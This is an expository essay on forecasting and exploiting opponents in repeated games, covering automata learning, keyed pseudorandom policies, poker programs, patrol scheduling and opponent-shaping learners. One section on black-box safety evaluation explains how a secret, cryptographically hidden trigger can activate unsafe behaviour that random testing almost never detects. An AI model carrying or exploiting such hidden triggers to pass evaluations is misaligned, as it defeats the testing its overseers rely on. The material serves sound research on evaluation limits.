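An observer who cannot experiment freely can still forecast each move by Bayesian weighting of candidate policies. This method has its own guarantee, stated in terms of log loss. If the observer gave probability f to the move the target then made, the loss for that round is −ln f. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 0.01 for a probability of 0.99.

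Suppose that the true policy starts with prior weight w. The probability that the observer gives to a whole series of moves is a weighted sum over all the candidates, so it is at least w times the probability under the true policy. Probabilities of successive moves multiply, so their log losses add up. Taking logarithms gives

observer's total loss ≤ true policy's total loss + ln(1/w).

The observer's total expected loss therefore exceeds that of someone who knows the policy by at most ln(1/w), however long the game lasts. If w is one in a million, the limit is 13.8, about the loss from giving each of two possible moves a 50% chance for 20 rounds. If the expected excess reaches that limit, the observer's later forecasts can have no higher total expected loss than those of someone who knows the policy.

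The bound guarantees nothing if the true policy is not on the list, because w is then zero. Game theorists call the requirement that the true policy have some weight a "grain of truth". The Alignment Forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* calls this requirement very strict when rational players are learning about each other. It is easy to satisfy when the observer is predicting a small automaton, because the observer can list every possibility.

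Take a target with five states, two possible moves of its own and two possible moves by the observer. Each state has one of two outputs, which gives 2⁵ combinations. Each of the ten pairs of a state and an observer's move leads to one of five states, which gives 5¹⁰. The total is

2⁵ × 5¹⁰ = 312,500,000 labelled machines.

With equal weights, ln(1/w) is 19.6. An observer who always predicts the output given by most of the surviving machines eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, and so makes at most 28 mistakes. This limit is higher than necessary because many machines differ only in how their states are numbered. The four states other than the starting state can be numbered in 24 ways, so there are at most 13 million different behaviours, and the limit falls to 23 mistakes.

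As targets grow, the number of mistakes rises slowly but the amount of computation rises quickly. For ten states there are about 10²³ labelled machines. A majority-vote predictor would make at most 76 mistakes, but no computer could compute every machine's prediction before each move. *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata* gives a matching result for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A player with unlimited memory can effectively predict a k-state automaton once the number of rounds is much larger than k log k. The logarithm of the number of machines grows at the same rate.

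Economists have applied the same idea to people. *The Ghost in the Machine* uses Bayesian inference to estimate which automata best describe the choices of experimental subjects in repeated games.

### Good forecasts that leave the observer ignorant

These limits apply only to mistakes on the path the game actually takes. Consider three targets: one that always cooperates, tit-for-tat, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the observer defects once and then defects forever. If the observer always cooperates, all three cooperate in every round. The observer can predict a million moves without error and still not know how the target would respond to a defection. Bayes' rule does not help, because all three targets fit the record equally well, so their relative weights never change.

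Whether accurate forecasts are enough for a high score depends on the game. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) compares two games in which each player chooses 0 or 1. In penny-matching, the observer scores a point for making the same choice as the target. It misses a point only when it forecasts wrongly, so if the number of wrong forecasts is limited, its average score approaches the maximum. In the game called contract, the observer scores only if both play 1. Correctly forecasting a 0 earns nothing, so the observer also has to steer the target towards playing 1.

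One family of targets in their study shows the conflict. A round is a sacrifice if the target played 1 and the observer, who could have scored, played 0. Suppose the target plays 1 when there was a sacrifice exactly two or four rounds earlier, and 0 otherwise, and the record so far contains a single sacrifice, in round 0. An observer who knows this rule and takes every available point scores in rounds 2 and 4. From round 6 on, there is no sacrifice two or four rounds earlier, so the target plays 0 forever. The observer forecasts every move correctly but scores only two points in total.

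An observer can keep scoring once every four rounds by sacrificing in round 4, scoring in round 6, sacrificing in round 8 and so on. Freund and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that learns such a pattern without knowing the rule. It first sacrifices at every opportunity to learn how often it can make the target play 1, then alternates between sacrificing and scoring. Over the long run, it earns at least half of the best possible payoff.

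### Combination locks

Some automata make even a thorough search impractical. Fortnow and Whang describe a target that defects until the observer plays one particular sequence of moves. The target then cooperates as long as the observer defects, which gives the observer 4 points a round, the most the game allows. If the observer cooperates, the target goes back to defecting until the observer plays the sequence again.

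A lock with a combination of 20 moves needs only 21 states. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and the observer can't tell from the target's responses whether it is getting close. The observer can overlap its attempts so that each new move completes another combination, but the search may still take just over a million moves. During the search, the observer earns at most 1 point a round. Forecasting D every round would be correct throughout, so the target is very easy to predict even though it is very hard to exploit.

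L* could learn the lock quickly only because its teacher supplies counterexamples. If the observer proposed a model that always defects, the teacher would have to reply with a sequence that opens the lock. Without the teacher, the observer has to search for that sequence. Polynomial limits on learning automata therefore do not apply to a game against an uncooperative target.

Mor and colleagues show that a target can include such a lock and still play sensibly. Half of its states form a cycle of moves that gives both sides an agreed payoff, and the other half form a lock. Any departure from the cycle sends the observer into the lock. On the first pass, the observer has an even chance of choosing the right move in each state of the cycle. If the target has 20 states, 10 of them in the cycle, the observer has about one chance in a thousand of completing the cycle by luck.

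They then look for targets that an observer can learn. If the target is the simplest automaton that supports its payoffs, it must consist of one cycle, with similar states grouped together, and one uniform chain of punishments. There are fewer than 24Q³ such machines with Q states. For Q = 10 this is under 24,000, so a majority-vote predictor would make at most 14 mistakes. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the target is the simplest machine, and a designer who wants to keep outsiders from learning the target has no reason to choose that machine.

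Conversely, a program with many states can be easy to predict. A program that copies the observer's move from 20 rounds earlier has to remember 20 moves, so it has 1,048,576 states, but its rule fits in one sentence. In *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, Rivest and Schapire propose a different measure, called diversity. A test is a sequence of moves, and its result is the target's output at the end. Diversity is the number of different tests, counting two tests as the same if they give the same result from every state. The delayed copier has a diversity of only 22. Twenty tests each read one remembered move, and the longer tests add only two more, because each of them gives either C from every state or D from every state.

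### Targets that punish the probe

Grim trigger has only two states, and a single defection distinguishes it from a program that always cooperates. But that defection permanently reduces what the observer can earn against grim trigger. Suppose that 100 rounds remain and the observer has been cooperating. Continuing to cooperate will earn 300 points against either program. Defecting throughout will earn 400 if the target always cooperates. Against grim trigger, the first defection earns 4 points and the remaining 99 rounds earn at most 1 each, for a total of at most 103.

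The experiment therefore gains 100 points in one case and loses 197 in the other, so it is worth running only if the observer thinks the chance of grim trigger is below about 34%. Against tit-for-tat, an observer who defects once and then cooperates loses only 2 points compared with steady cooperation.

Theorists have handled such "vengeful" targets in two ways. Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet excluded them by assuming that the target can always get from any state to any other. Fortnow and Whang allowed them but gave the observer a grace period, after which they compared the observer only with strategies that made the same early moves. This makes the theorem possible because an observer who triggers permanent punishment while learning can still pass the test by playing well from then on, though it does not recover the lost points.

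Fortnow and Whang also construct a target that punishes predictable observers and runs efficiently, but is not a finite automaton. The game is divided into phases, each twice as long as the last, and each phase tests one candidate program for the observer. If that program would have produced the observer's move in an earlier round within a specified number of steps, the target defects for the whole phase. Any observer that is a computer program fails such a test infinitely often. The observer gets at most 1 point a round in a failed phase, and by its end that phase makes up about half of the game so far, so the long-run payoff is at most 2.5 points a round. A strategy that no computer could carry out would get 4.

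In matching pennies this defence is useless, because the target cannot reduce the payoff from a correct forecast. An observer who works through a list of all efficient programs, keeping each one until it leads to a loss, eventually reaches the right program and wins every later round. The observer may lose an enormous number of rounds before then.

### Behaviour that random testing misses

A tester who can submit inputs freely avoids most of these costs but may still miss unusual behaviour. Suppose that a target behaves differently on a fraction ε of inputs, and that the tester draws inputs at random. The chance of missing the behaviour in m tests is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−mε). To see it with probability 1 − η, it is enough to run

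m = ln(1/η) / ε

tests, a count that Srivastava (2026) gives in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. For ε = 0.0001 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 30,000. A copy of the target that omitted the behaviour altogether would still have a fidelity of at least 99.99% on the same distribution of inputs.

Choosing the tests cleverly helps only if the triggering inputs share a feature that the tester can guess. Srivastava proves that if a random hash function scatters the triggers among the inputs, m tests find one with probability at most mε, even if the tester chooses each test after seeing all the earlier results. With ε = 0.0001, a thousand tests have at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger.

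The fraction ε depends on where the tests come from. In one of Srivastava's examples, testers evaluate a self-driving car on data that contain very little snow, and a customer then drives it in a region where snow falls on almost every trip. Inputs that make up 0.01% of the tester's data can make up 100% of the user's. If the tester's inputs never include snow, running more tests cannot correct for this.

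### Choices made with a secret key

The obstacles so far come from situations the observer has not reached. A designer can also make a target unpredictable in situations the observer sees all the time, for example by using a pseudorandom function. Such a function computes an output from a secret key and an input. By definition, no efficient procedure without the key can distinguish the function's outputs from those of a truly random function, even after requesting outputs for many inputs of its choice.

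Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s how to build such a function from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. The construction uses a generator that doubles the length of its input:

1. Feed the key into the generator and split the result into a left and a right half.
2. If the first bit of the input is 0, keep the left half. If it is 1, keep the right half.
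3. Feed that half back into the generator, and use the next bit of the input to choose again.
4. After the last bit, the remaining string is the output.

Computing the output for a 20-bit input takes 20 steps, and a single key determines the outputs for all 1,048,576 such inputs. If suitable generators exist, someone who has seen many of these outputs still cannot efficiently work out the rest.

A program for matching pennies could feed the round number into this function and play heads if the first bit of the output is 0, and tails otherwise. An efficient observer without the key would then do at most negligibly better than chance. Anyone who holds the key can recompute every move, so the developer can check after a match that the program followed its policy, and a partner with the key can coordinate with it in advance. Neither is possible with a program that draws truly random numbers,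 unless someone records the numbers. But a thief who copies the key and knows the rule can work out all past and future moves.

The observer can get enough information to identify the key, so the difficulty is purely computational. If the key has 128 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ candidate policies, and the majority-vote predictor from the five-state example would make at most 128 mistakes. A few more than 128 observed moves would usually identify the key. However, a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. The Bayesian bound still holds for this target, but no observer can carry out the calculation needed to achieve it.

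Such programs need not be large. Freund and colleagues point out that circuits of modest size can compute pseudorandom functions of the recent history of play, so we should not expect any efficient observer to learn to win at penny-matching against every such circuit. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) shows that some families of finite automata give answers that no efficient observer can predict noticeably better than chance from random examples, unless certain cryptographic problems, such as inverting the RSA encryption function, are easy to solve. The proof concerns automata that grow with the size of the cryptographic problem, so it does not show that a five-state program is hard to predict. It also does not cover observers who choose their own inputs, as L* does, although pseudorandom functions are hard for those observers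 to predict too.

A secret can hide a trigger as well as a choice. Srivastava shows, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that someone with secret information can activate unsafe behaviour that efficient testers have almost no chance of detecting. If the trigger were a single 128-bit password, ε would be 2⁻¹²⁸, and random testing would need about 10³⁹ tests by the count for rare behaviour.

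Keyed randomness can worsen a target's performance when some actions are better than others. Suppose a target has 20 legal moves, of which three are equally good and the rest are poor. It can use its key to choose among the three without playing worse, but an observer who knows which moves are good will still guess correctly a third of the time. To reduce that to one in 20, the target would have to make a poor move 85% of the time.

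If only one move is good, a target can't be unpredictable without lowering its score. Suppose the second-best move is worth 10 points less than the best. A target that plays it one time in ten loses an average of 1 point a move, and an observer who always forecasts the best move is still right 90% of the time. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a target that chooses by keyed coin flips against tit-for-tat averages 2 points a round, whereas steady cooperation would average 3. In matching pennies, the same coin flips don't lower the target's average score against an opponent that can't be exploited, because heads and tails are then equally good.

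## Poker programs and patrols that randomise

If a target chooses its moves at random, an observer can learn how often it makes each move but not which one comes next. A program can get the same effect from numbers that only look random, if it generates them with a secret key. Poker players and security patrols also randomise, because an opponent could exploit any pattern in their choices.

Suppose a target plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An observer who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 a round. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.1. The bias is hard to confirm because an unbiased player would play rock a third of the time, which is close to 40%. To tell the two rates apart, the observer needs an estimate accurate to within half the difference, or 1/30. This takes about 1,660 rounds at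 95% confidence, by the Hoeffding count.

The observer can start playing paper long before then, since paper breaks even on average against an unbiased player. But even after 100 rounds of paper, when the expected profit is 10 points, bad luck would still leave the observer behind about one time in ten.

### Policies that a player can publish

Some mixed strategies give an observer nothing to exploit. Suppose a guard can protect one of two warehouses each night. Warehouse A holds goods worth 2 million dollars and warehouse B 1 million. A thief takes everything from an unguarded warehouse and nothing from a guarded one. If the guard chooses A with probability p, the thief can expect 2(1 − p) million from A and p million from B. At p = 1/2, A is the better target and yields 1 million on average. At p = 0.8, B is the better target and yields 0.8 million. The guard does best at p = 2/3, where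 either warehouse yields about 0.67 million.

The guard could post this policy on the gate, as long as the result of each night's draw stayed secret. A thief who read the policy could average no more than 0.67 million a night, which is what they would average by picking a warehouse blindly.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a policy for each side. If x and y are the two players' policies and u(x, y) is the first player's average payoff, then

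max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

On the left, the first player announces a policy and the second replies to it. On the right, the second player announces first. The two sides are equal, so neither player loses anything by announcing first. Their common value is the value of the game, and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. A player who follows an equilibrium policy exactly gains nothing by keeping it secret.

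An equilibrium policy offers this protection but may fail to profit from a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

The guarantee fails when there are more than two players. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. If all three flip fair coins, they are in equilibrium and break even on average. But if one announces that it will keep flipping, the others can both show heads every time. The announcer is then the odd one out in half the rounds and loses an average of 1 point a round.

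It also fails when players share interests. Two friends want to meet at one of two stations. If each flips a coin to choose a station, they are in equilibrium but meet only half the time. Secrecy harms them, because they would always meet if one told the other where she was going.

### Cards that the observer never sees

Two-player poker is zero-sum, but full-size versions are too large for anyone to have calculated an exact equilibrium by hand, and most players have habits worth finding. These habits are hard to find because a player's choices depend on private cards. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) tested his method on Kuhn poker, which uses only a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in a dollar and gets one card. The first player can bet another dollar, and the second must then call (match the bet) or fold (give up the pot). Both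 players show their cards after a call, and neither does after a fold.

Suppose the observer holds the king and bets. The target is equally likely to hold the queen or the jack, and when it holds the queen, it calls with unknown probability c. The probability that a bet leads to a call showing a queen is therefore c/2, so the observer can estimate c by doubling the frequency of such calls. After n bets, the expected squared error of this estimate is c(2 − c)/n. If the target also showed its card after folding, the error would be about 2c(1 − c)/n. Hiding the folded cards therefore raises the number of hands needed for a given precision by half when c is 0.5 and triples it when c is 0.8.

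Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, hides far more information. Each player has two private cards, and after the first three shared cards appear, the target could be holding any of 1,081 pairs. A Bayesian observer has to add up the probability of the target's actions over all of them. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) describes a worse problem in Vexbot, a rival program that relied on plain tallies. A run of showdowns could lead Vexbot to estimate that its opponent always had a winning hand. It then folded so often that it never saw the cards that would have corrected this estimate.

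### Choosing from a list of candidates

Southey and colleagues wanted a method that worked within 200 hands, because matches against people are short. They tested it on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck and two rounds of betting. Before each match, their program drew 1,000 candidate policies at random from a broad prior, then reweighted them by Bayes' rule after every hand. It won more on average than either Vexbot or an equilibrium player did over 1,000 matches against opponents drawn from the same prior. They acknowledge that drawing opponents from the program's own prior is the most favourable test for a Bayesian program.

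In matches against the equilibrium player, a single candidate outweighed the other 999 in fewer than 20 hands. That was far too few hands to measure how often the target took each action. A random sample of 1,000 policies is also very unlikely to have contained the equilibrium, so the program had settled on the least bad candidate.

Results were weaker in Texas hold'em, where a player almost never meets the same situation twice. There the researchers used a prior built by a poker expert, who described each policy with ten numbers, such as how often the player bluffs. Over 280 matches of 200 hands, the Bayesian program did about as well as the tallying program, with a small lead towards the end.

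Ganzfried proves that more hands would not necessarily correct a badly chosen list. Suppose a target plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and the observer's three candidates have these probabilities:

- 0.2 rock, 0.4 paper, 0.4 scissors
- 0.6 rock, 0.3 paper, 0.1 scissors
- 0.2 rock, 0.3 paper, 0.5 scissors

A model that gave the three candidates equal weight would match the true policy exactly, but Bayes' rule does not keep the weights equal. Three rounds containing one of each move have probability proportional to 0.032 under the first candidate, 0.018 under the second and 0.030 under the third. After 300 rounds with equal numbers of each move, the first candidate outweighs the third by about 635 to 1. The observer then plays scissors every time, expecting to gain 0.2 a round, but on average gains nothing.

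Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible policies for the most probable one. He formulates the problem so that any local optimum is also a global one, which lets a standard optimisation method solve it efficiently. The estimate converges on the target's true policy if the target never changes and the observer keeps making moves that together reveal the whole policy. An observer that always plays the best reply to its current model may not reveal the whole policy, for the same reason that Vexbot got stuck.

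Ganzfried compared the methods over 3,000 hands of Kuhn poker against each of 100 random targets. An observer who knew the target's policy would have won an average of $0.576 a hand. The new method won $0.573, the version that replied to a weighted average of ten sampled candidates won $0.557, and the most profitable equilibrium policy won $0.173. The sampling method's theoretical flaw therefore cost it about 3% of the available profit. But Kuhn poker gives the target only six decision points, and Ganzfried expects that larger games may need exponentially more samples.

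### The cost of trusting a model

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) modelled full-size programs for limit Texas hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes. They measured winnings in points, each worth a thousandth of a small bet, the stake in the first two betting rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 points a hand. Luck matters so much that a player who is 10 points a hand stronger than an opponent needs more than a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

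To build each model, the researchers had the target play about 5 million hands against a simple program that called and raised with equal probability. They grouped similar cards together, which reduced the game from about 10¹⁸ states to 6.45 billion, and counted how often the target took each action in each situation. Then they calculated the best reply to the model. Even 1 million hands could give a reasonable reply.

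The best reply was very profitable against the program it was meant for but usually did poorly against others, so Johanson and colleagues also calculated a hedged reply. They assumed that the target followed the model with probability p and otherwise played whatever would hurt the observer most. They then solved that game for an equilibrium. With p = 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and with p = 1 it is the best reply. They chose p for each target so that the hedged reply could lose only about 100 points a hand to a perfect opponent.

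| Target | Equilibrium program against target | Best reply against target | Hedged reply against target | Best reply against all eight programs | Hedged reply against all eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

The last two columns are averages over the same eight opponents. The equilibrium program averaged 56 against them. PsOpti4 and S2298 were competent programs, and A60 and A80 were failed experiments. Yet the best reply to PsOpti4 lost 227 points a hand to A60, which the equilibrium program beat easily. The hedged replies kept most of the profit against the competent targets and avoided the heavy losses.

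These models had plenty of data. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, varied the amount from 100 to 1 million games, with an overly aggressive program as the target. Below 100,000 games, putting more trust in the model made the hedged reply win less from the target than an equilibrium policy would, and made it easier for others to exploit. The records even showed both players' cards in every game, which an ordinary opponent would not see.

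Much of the damage came from situations the target had never faced in the data. The model's default for those situations was that the target would call. A million games of the target playing against itself did not help, because the target kept avoiding the same situations.

Johanson and Bowling solved this by setting trust separately for each situation. In one version, trust starts at zero, rises in proportion to the number of observations and reaches its maximum at ten. Where the observer has no data, it prepares for the worst possible opponent. Replies built this way did at least as well as an equilibrium policy against the target even with 100 games, although the extra profit from 100 or 1,000 games was very small.

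The best possible strategy against this target would have won only 28 points a hand in the simplified game. Results vary by about 6,000 points a hand, so an observer would have to play about 176,000 hands to distinguish that profit clearly from luck.

### Libratus and the four professionals

In January 2017 four professional players had 20 days to find weaknesses in Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who developed Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University, give the game's number of decision points as 10¹⁶¹. They chose the two-player game partly because players at a larger table could collude.

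No computer can solve a game of this size exactly, so Libratus began with an approximate equilibrium for a smaller game that included only some bet sizes. If an opponent bet $101, for example, the program could treat it as $100. Such rounding is harmless when the difference is small, but it makes the program's replies to bets between the included sizes imperfect. A player who finds a size the program handles badly can exploit it repeatedly.

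Libratus had two defences. From the third betting round at the latest, it calculated a more detailed policy for the rest of the hand that included the opponent's actual bet. For the early rounds, it relied on overnight repairs. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, a program analysed each day's play for weaknesses that the professionals had found, ranked them, and fixed the top three with a supercomputer. Brown and Sandholm explain that the fixes added missing bets to the smaller game and calculated equilibrium replies to them. The developers could in principle have done this beforehand, but there were far too many possible bets, so they used the professionals' choices to identify the ones that mattered.

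The professionals studied together throughout the match, so each could use what the others had noticed. They played 120,000 hands, or about 6,000 a day, but each day's hands covered so many different situations that they gave limited evidence about any one bias. Even in rock-paper-scissors, a single bias can take 1,660 rounds to confirm. The more the professionals used a promising bet, the more likely Libratus was to repair its reply. Sandholm said they also became more aggressive early in the hand, no doubt to avoid the later rounds, where the program was strongest.

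Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead and beat each of the four individually. According to Communications of the ACM, it won 14.7 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per hundred hands, with 99.98% statistical significance. The final margin does not show how much the overnight repairs contributed. Libratus used the professionals' moves only to find errors in its own policy, not to exploit their habits.

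### Watching a patrol

Security agencies have used similar calculations to schedule patrols. At Los Angeles International Airport, a system called ARMOR chose police checkpoint locations at random, with probabilities that depended on the value of each target. Designers of such systems usually assume that an attacker knows these probabilities exactly.

Real attackers know less. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, by An, Kempe and colleagues, describes an attacker who drives around the airport entrances on 20 days, notes where the checkpoints are, and attacks a week later. In the warehouse example, a thief would learn little from watching for 20 nights, because by the Hoeffding count it takes 266 nights to distinguish a guard who protects A on two-thirds of nights from one who protects it on half.

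Observing the guard more often can leave the attacker worse off. An and colleagues consider one guard and two targets, worth 1 and 0.99. An attacker who has seen the guard once always attacks the target that was unprotected. The guard does best by protecting both about equally, and the attacker gains 0.497 on average. An attacker who has seen the guard twice may have seen each target protected once, and will then attack the more valuable one. A guard who expects this can protect that target about 61% of the time, which reduces the attacker's average gain to 0.469. To do this, the guard has to know how many observations the attacker has made.

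An and colleagues measured how much a defender loses by planning for an attacker who knows everything, using randomly generated games with five targets and payoffs between −100 and 100. When the attacker had made only one observation, the defender scored 49.3 points less than with the best plan for that attacker. After ten observations, the gap was still 26.2 points. These losses are large, but the simulated attacker learned very slowly because it began by assuming that all five targets had equal protection and gave that assumption as much weight as 55 observations. The defender knew this and could take advantage of it.

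Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, reach a more reassuring conclusion for zero-sum games. Their attacker has no prior and simply believes the frequencies it has seen. A defender who uses the equilibrium policy can never do worse against this attacker than against a fully informed one, by the minimax argument. The remaining question is how much more a defender could gain by planning for exactly k observations. If there are m guards and each can cover up to d targets, the proof limits the extra gain to

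2√(ln(mdk + 1)/k) + 2/(mdk + 1),

on a scale where the defender's payoff runs from −1 to 1. The total number of targets makes no difference.

For one guard who covers one target, this limit is 0.06 after 10,000 observations and 0.17 after 1,000. After 20 it is 0.88, nearly half the scale, so the theorem guarantees little against an attacker who watches for 20 days. The true gap may be much smaller. Blum and colleagues also construct a game where the extra gain after k observations is roughly 0.16/√(k + 1), or about 0.035 after 20.

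The gap can stay large if the guards cover very many targets and the attacker makes few observations. Suppose there are 20 equally valuable targets and six patrol plans, each covering ten of them. The plans can be arranged so that each target is in exactly three of them, but any three plans leave at least one target uncovered. An attacker who watches for three nights will therefore always find a target that was unguarded on all three. If it attacks that target, it meets a guard half the time.

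Outside zero-sum games, a defender may want the attacker to watch for longer. In an example from Blum and colleagues, the attacker values two sites equally, but the defender much prefers an attack on site 1. The defender scores 1 for stopping an attack at site 1 and 0 for failing to stop it, while the scores at site 2 are 0 and −1. If the guard spends half the nights at each site, which one looks weaker to the attacker depends on chance, and the defender averages 0. If the guard instead spends 45% of nights at site 1 and 55% at site 2, an attacker who has watched for about 270 nights will choose site 1 with 95% probability, and the defender will average about 0.4.

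All these calculations assume that the attacker cannot see where the guards are on the day of the attack. In *Adversarial patrolling games*, Vorobeychik, An and Tambe (2012) study attackers who can see a patrol's current position and work out where it could go next. If a guard needs an hour to walk from warehouse A to warehouse B, a thief who sees the guard at A has an hour at B, however carefully the guard randomises the route.

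## Agents that keep learning while they play

Most of the guards and poker programs described so far kept one policy throughout play, and even Libratus repaired its policy only overnight. Many learning programs change their policy after every game or batch of games, so their past moves came from policies they no longer use. Their learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into the next policy, stays the same. An observer who infers this rule can forecast how the policy will change, and may also be able to steer those changes, because the observer's own moves are part of the target's experience.

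### A learner that follows its payoff

Gradient learning is a common rule of this kind. The learner estimates how its payoff would change if it altered its policy slightly, then takes a small step in the direction that increases the payoff. Suppose that two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which each loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. The target cooperates with probability p, plays a batch of rounds and then adjusts p. If the observer cooperates with probability q regardless of what the target does, the target's average payoff is

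2q − p − 2.

A higher p always lowers this payoff. With a step size of 0.1, p falls by 0.1 after each batch until the target always defects.

If the observer instead cooperates with probability a after the target cooperates and b after it defects, each unit increase in p changes the target's payoff by 2(a − b) − 1. The target therefore learns to cooperate whenever a − b is more than one half. Against tit-for-tat, where a = 1 and b = 0, the same learning rule that lowered p before now raises it by 0.1 after each batch.

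The observer can do better than tit-for-tat by setting a = 0.6 and b = 0. The target still learns to cooperate every time, but the observer cooperates in only 60% of rounds, so the observer averages −0.6 and the target −1.8. The observer does slightly better still by alternating between defection and tit-for-tat. Once the target always cooperates, the observer defects for a whole batch and scores 0 a round while the target scores −3. The target then lowers p to 0.9. The observer plays tit-for-tat for the next batch, both players average −1.1, and p returns to 1. Over the cycle the observer averages −0.55 and the target −2.05, which is less than the target could have guaranteed by always defecting.

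To plan such a cycle, the observer needs to know the step size. With 100 rounds per batch, the observed frequency of cooperation is within 0.14 of p at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, so a single step of 0.1 is hard to see. But if the observer defects for ten batches, the fall in p from 1 to 0.1 is obvious.

### Anticipating the next learning step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built this kind of foresight into a learning rule known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the observer's and target's policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A naive gradient learner treats the other player as fixed and increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA instead increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ is the step that a naive target would take next. For small steps, the observer's update is approximately

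δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to each player's parameters, and δ and η are step sizes. The first term is ordinary gradient learning. The second term multiplies how much a change in the target is worth to the observer by how much the observer influences that change.

In the example above, suppose a, b and p all start at one half. Ordinary learning gives both a and b a slope of −0.5, so the observer cooperates less after either move. If η is 0.2, LOLA's second term adds 0.8 to the slope for a and subtracts 0.8 from the slope for b, making them +0.3 and −1.3. The observer therefore cooperates more often after cooperation and much less often after defection, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

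Foerster and colleagues let both players remember the previous round. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners ended with an average score of −1.98 per round, close to the score for constant defection, while pairs of LOLA agents ended with −1.06. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54.

These agents could read each other's parameters. In a second version, the observer estimates the target's parameters from its moves by choosing the values that make the recent moves most probable:

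θ̂₂ = the θ₂ that maximises Σ log π(uₜ | sₜ),

where π(uₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the target's move uₜ in situation sₜ. The observer then uses θ̂₂ in the LOLA update. Foerster and colleagues compared the two versions in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Each player gains a point for any coin but costs the other player 2 points by taking one of the other's colour. Naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them. If indiscriminate play gives 50%, estimation kept about a third of the improvement. Both players used LOLA in this test, so it measured how well they cooperated rather than how accurately they forecast.

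Foerster and colleagues attribute the weaker result to errors in the estimated parameters, which the observer can never recover exactly from behaviour. Such errors matter more when the target learns. Suppose one network multiplies a positive input by 1 and then by 1 again, while another multiplies it by 10 and then by 0.1. Both return the input unchanged. Now suppose training rewards a higher output for an input of 1. After one gradient step of size 0.01, the first network returns 1.02 and the second returns 2.00. So an observer who perfectly copies the target's current behaviour may still be badly wrong about its next policy.

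LOLA also depends on assumptions about how the target learns. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA's assumed learning rate may differ from the real one, and that LOLA is inconsistent against any target that isn't a naive learner. The error can lead to large losses in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each loses 100 points if neither swerves. When two LOLA agents played, each tried to make the other swerve, and they averaged about −86 points. *LOQA* (2024) lists several later methods that try to fix such problems, including COLA.

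### Treating the learner as part of the environment

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that treats a whole series of games as one larger game. In each turn of the larger game, the observer chooses a policy, plays the target with it and collects the payoff, and then the target updates. The observer learns by trial and error which sequence of policies earns the most over the series. It does this without the formula for the target's next step, and without knowing the target's learning rule or payoffs.

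In the prisoner's dilemma, each series lasted for 100 updates. The averages against a naive learner were:

| Observer's method | What the observer used | Observer's score | Naive learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | Target's current policy | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Target's policy, payoffs and learning step | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Target's current policy and many training series | −0.51 | −2.14 |

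M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then switched repeatedly between defecting outright and a policy that rewarded cooperation just enough to sustain it. Lu and colleagues also report that M-FOS beat LOLA when trained with the better of two methods, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. With the other method, the two nearly tied, at −1.03 to −1.02.

M-FOS had access to its opponent's current policy in the prisoner's dilemma, but only to past play in the Coin Game. It still scored 44.3 in the Coin Game against an ordinary learner, which scored −24.6. Two ordinary learners playing each other scored 4.3 each.

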